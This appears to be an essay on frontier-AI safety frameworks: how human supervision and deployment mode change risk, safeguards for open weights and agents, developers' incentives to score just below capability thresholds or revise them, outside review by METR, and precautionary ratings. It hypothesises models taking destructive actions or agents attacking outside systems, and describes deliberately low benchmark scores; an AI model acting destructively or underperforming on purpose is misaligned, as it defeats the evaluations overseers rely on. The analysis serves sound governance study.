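Supervision can matter more than a small difference in ability. Suppose a model does something destructive in one session out of 10,000. A company that runs 100 sessions a day, with a person who catches 90% of the destructive actions, would suffer one about every 1,000 days. If it ran 100,000 sessions a day with nobody watching, it would suffer ten a day, even though the model and its benchmark scores were the same. These figures are invented, but they show why OpenAI considers a model's access as well as its capabilities when it judges its protections.

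The Levels of Autonomy are less useful for choosing safeguards against deliberate misuse. A model that advises a security team and one that advises a criminal gang both count as consultants, although only the second needs to be stopped. To prevent misuse, developers mainly need to know who has access to the model and whether they can revoke that access.

Open weights make the largest difference to which safeguards are effective. Almost none of the ASL-3 protections would still work on a model that anyone can download. Protecting the weights from theft would be pointless, users could remove a request filter, and the developer would have no accounts to close. The developer could try to remove the dangerous knowledge or decide not to release the weights, but only before the first download.

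A benchmark could deal with this by listing safeguards for each combination of capability and use. For the tag "takes control of a hardened company network from a position inside it", an invented table might begin like this:

| How people use the model | Main concern | Safeguards to consider |
|---|---|---|
| Public chat, without tools | criminals ask for advice | request filter, account monitoring |
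| Public agent with internet access | criminals let it carry out attacks | identity checks, limits on tools, monitoring of actions |
| Agent in the developer's own training systems | it attacks outside systems | no internet access, isolated machines, monitoring |
| Open weights | users remove the protections | tests before release, and possibly no release |

Making the table takes more work than attaching one set of safeguards to each level, and a developer can't know every use in advance. But the list of uses would be short, and most of it would also apply to biology.

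### Reasons to score low

If a high score on a public benchmark brings expensive duties, developers have a reason to score lower. Suppose a score of 60% triggers safeguards that cost a company $300 million a year. A model that scores 61% is hardly more dangerous than one that scores 59%, but the lower score saves the company $300 million a year. The company could stay below 60% without cheating, by stopping work on its harness a little early or letting refusals count as wrong answers.

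A developer can also change the threshold instead of the score. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research twice in 2026, while its research was speeding up. Its explanation for the July revision is sensible, since the threshold is meant to detect runaway progress. The revision also didn't prevent the company from declaring the threshold met four months later. But a company that wanted to delay an inconvenient finding could have made the same change and given the same explanation.

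Lighter duties reduce a company's temptation to deny that it has reached a level. Under version 3.4, declaring the automated-research threshold met didn't force Anthropic to stop training. Anthropic also made the declaration while preparing to sell shares to the public, when leaving a known risk out of its filings could have exposed it to lawsuits. Admitting that it had reached the threshold may have been the easier choice. This is an advantage of flexible policies, but a level that is easy to admit may also change little about how the company behaves.

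Outside testers can catch a result that the developer missed or preferred not to see. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold by then, almost four months before Anthropic declared that it had. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as going further and reading the evidence as a sign that the threshold had been crossed.

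METR depended on Anthropic for its data, though. Scripps News reports in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment for such work but does accept model access and free usage, and that Anthropic's redactions kept it from giving more detailed estimates. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything important. This is useful because it lets readers know that something is missing, but they still can't check what was removed.

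Version 3.4 requires a full outside review only if a risk report covers a highly capable model and the report's public version omits information a reviewer would need. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. Anthropic's executives still decide whether a model is highly capable, so an outside review can't correct that judgement unless the Trust asks for the review.

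Fixing thresholds in advance makes it harder to change them after seeing a model's score. The Frontier Model Forum adds that without such thresholds, decisions about safeguards may become ad hoc. A developer can still revise a threshold between models, as the frameworks' histories show. It would be better to judge each model by the thresholds in force when its training began, and also publish its result under any newer ones. The developer could then correct a bad threshold without immediately benefiting from the correction.

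Under **precautionary ratings**, a developer has to add safeguards whenever it can't rule a level out, so it no longer benefits from an inconclusive result. The developer couldn't rule the level out for the earlier model, which solved 18 of 40 tasks when the cut score was 50%. If the model had solved 180 of 400, its confidence interval would have run from about 40% to just under 50%, and the developer could have ruled the level out. The rule therefore gives an honest developer a reason to pay for a larger test. It doesn't stop a developer from deliberately getting a low score on a large test, so it works best together with outside testers.

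Competition makes this harder, because a developer that admits to a high level may have to slow down while its rivals carry on. By December 2026, both leading companies were asking for common rules. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators working inside the companies, and limits on the speed of self-improvement. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a plan that would require developers to show that their safeguards are adequate at each successive threshold. The first check would assess how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI hasn't specified the threshold or what a developer would have to do to pass.

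Under common rules, developers would no longer fear that being honest would give a competitor the lead. But it would also become more valuable to be the one developer that stays just below the cut score while everyone else slows down, which strengthens the case for having outsiders set the cut scores.
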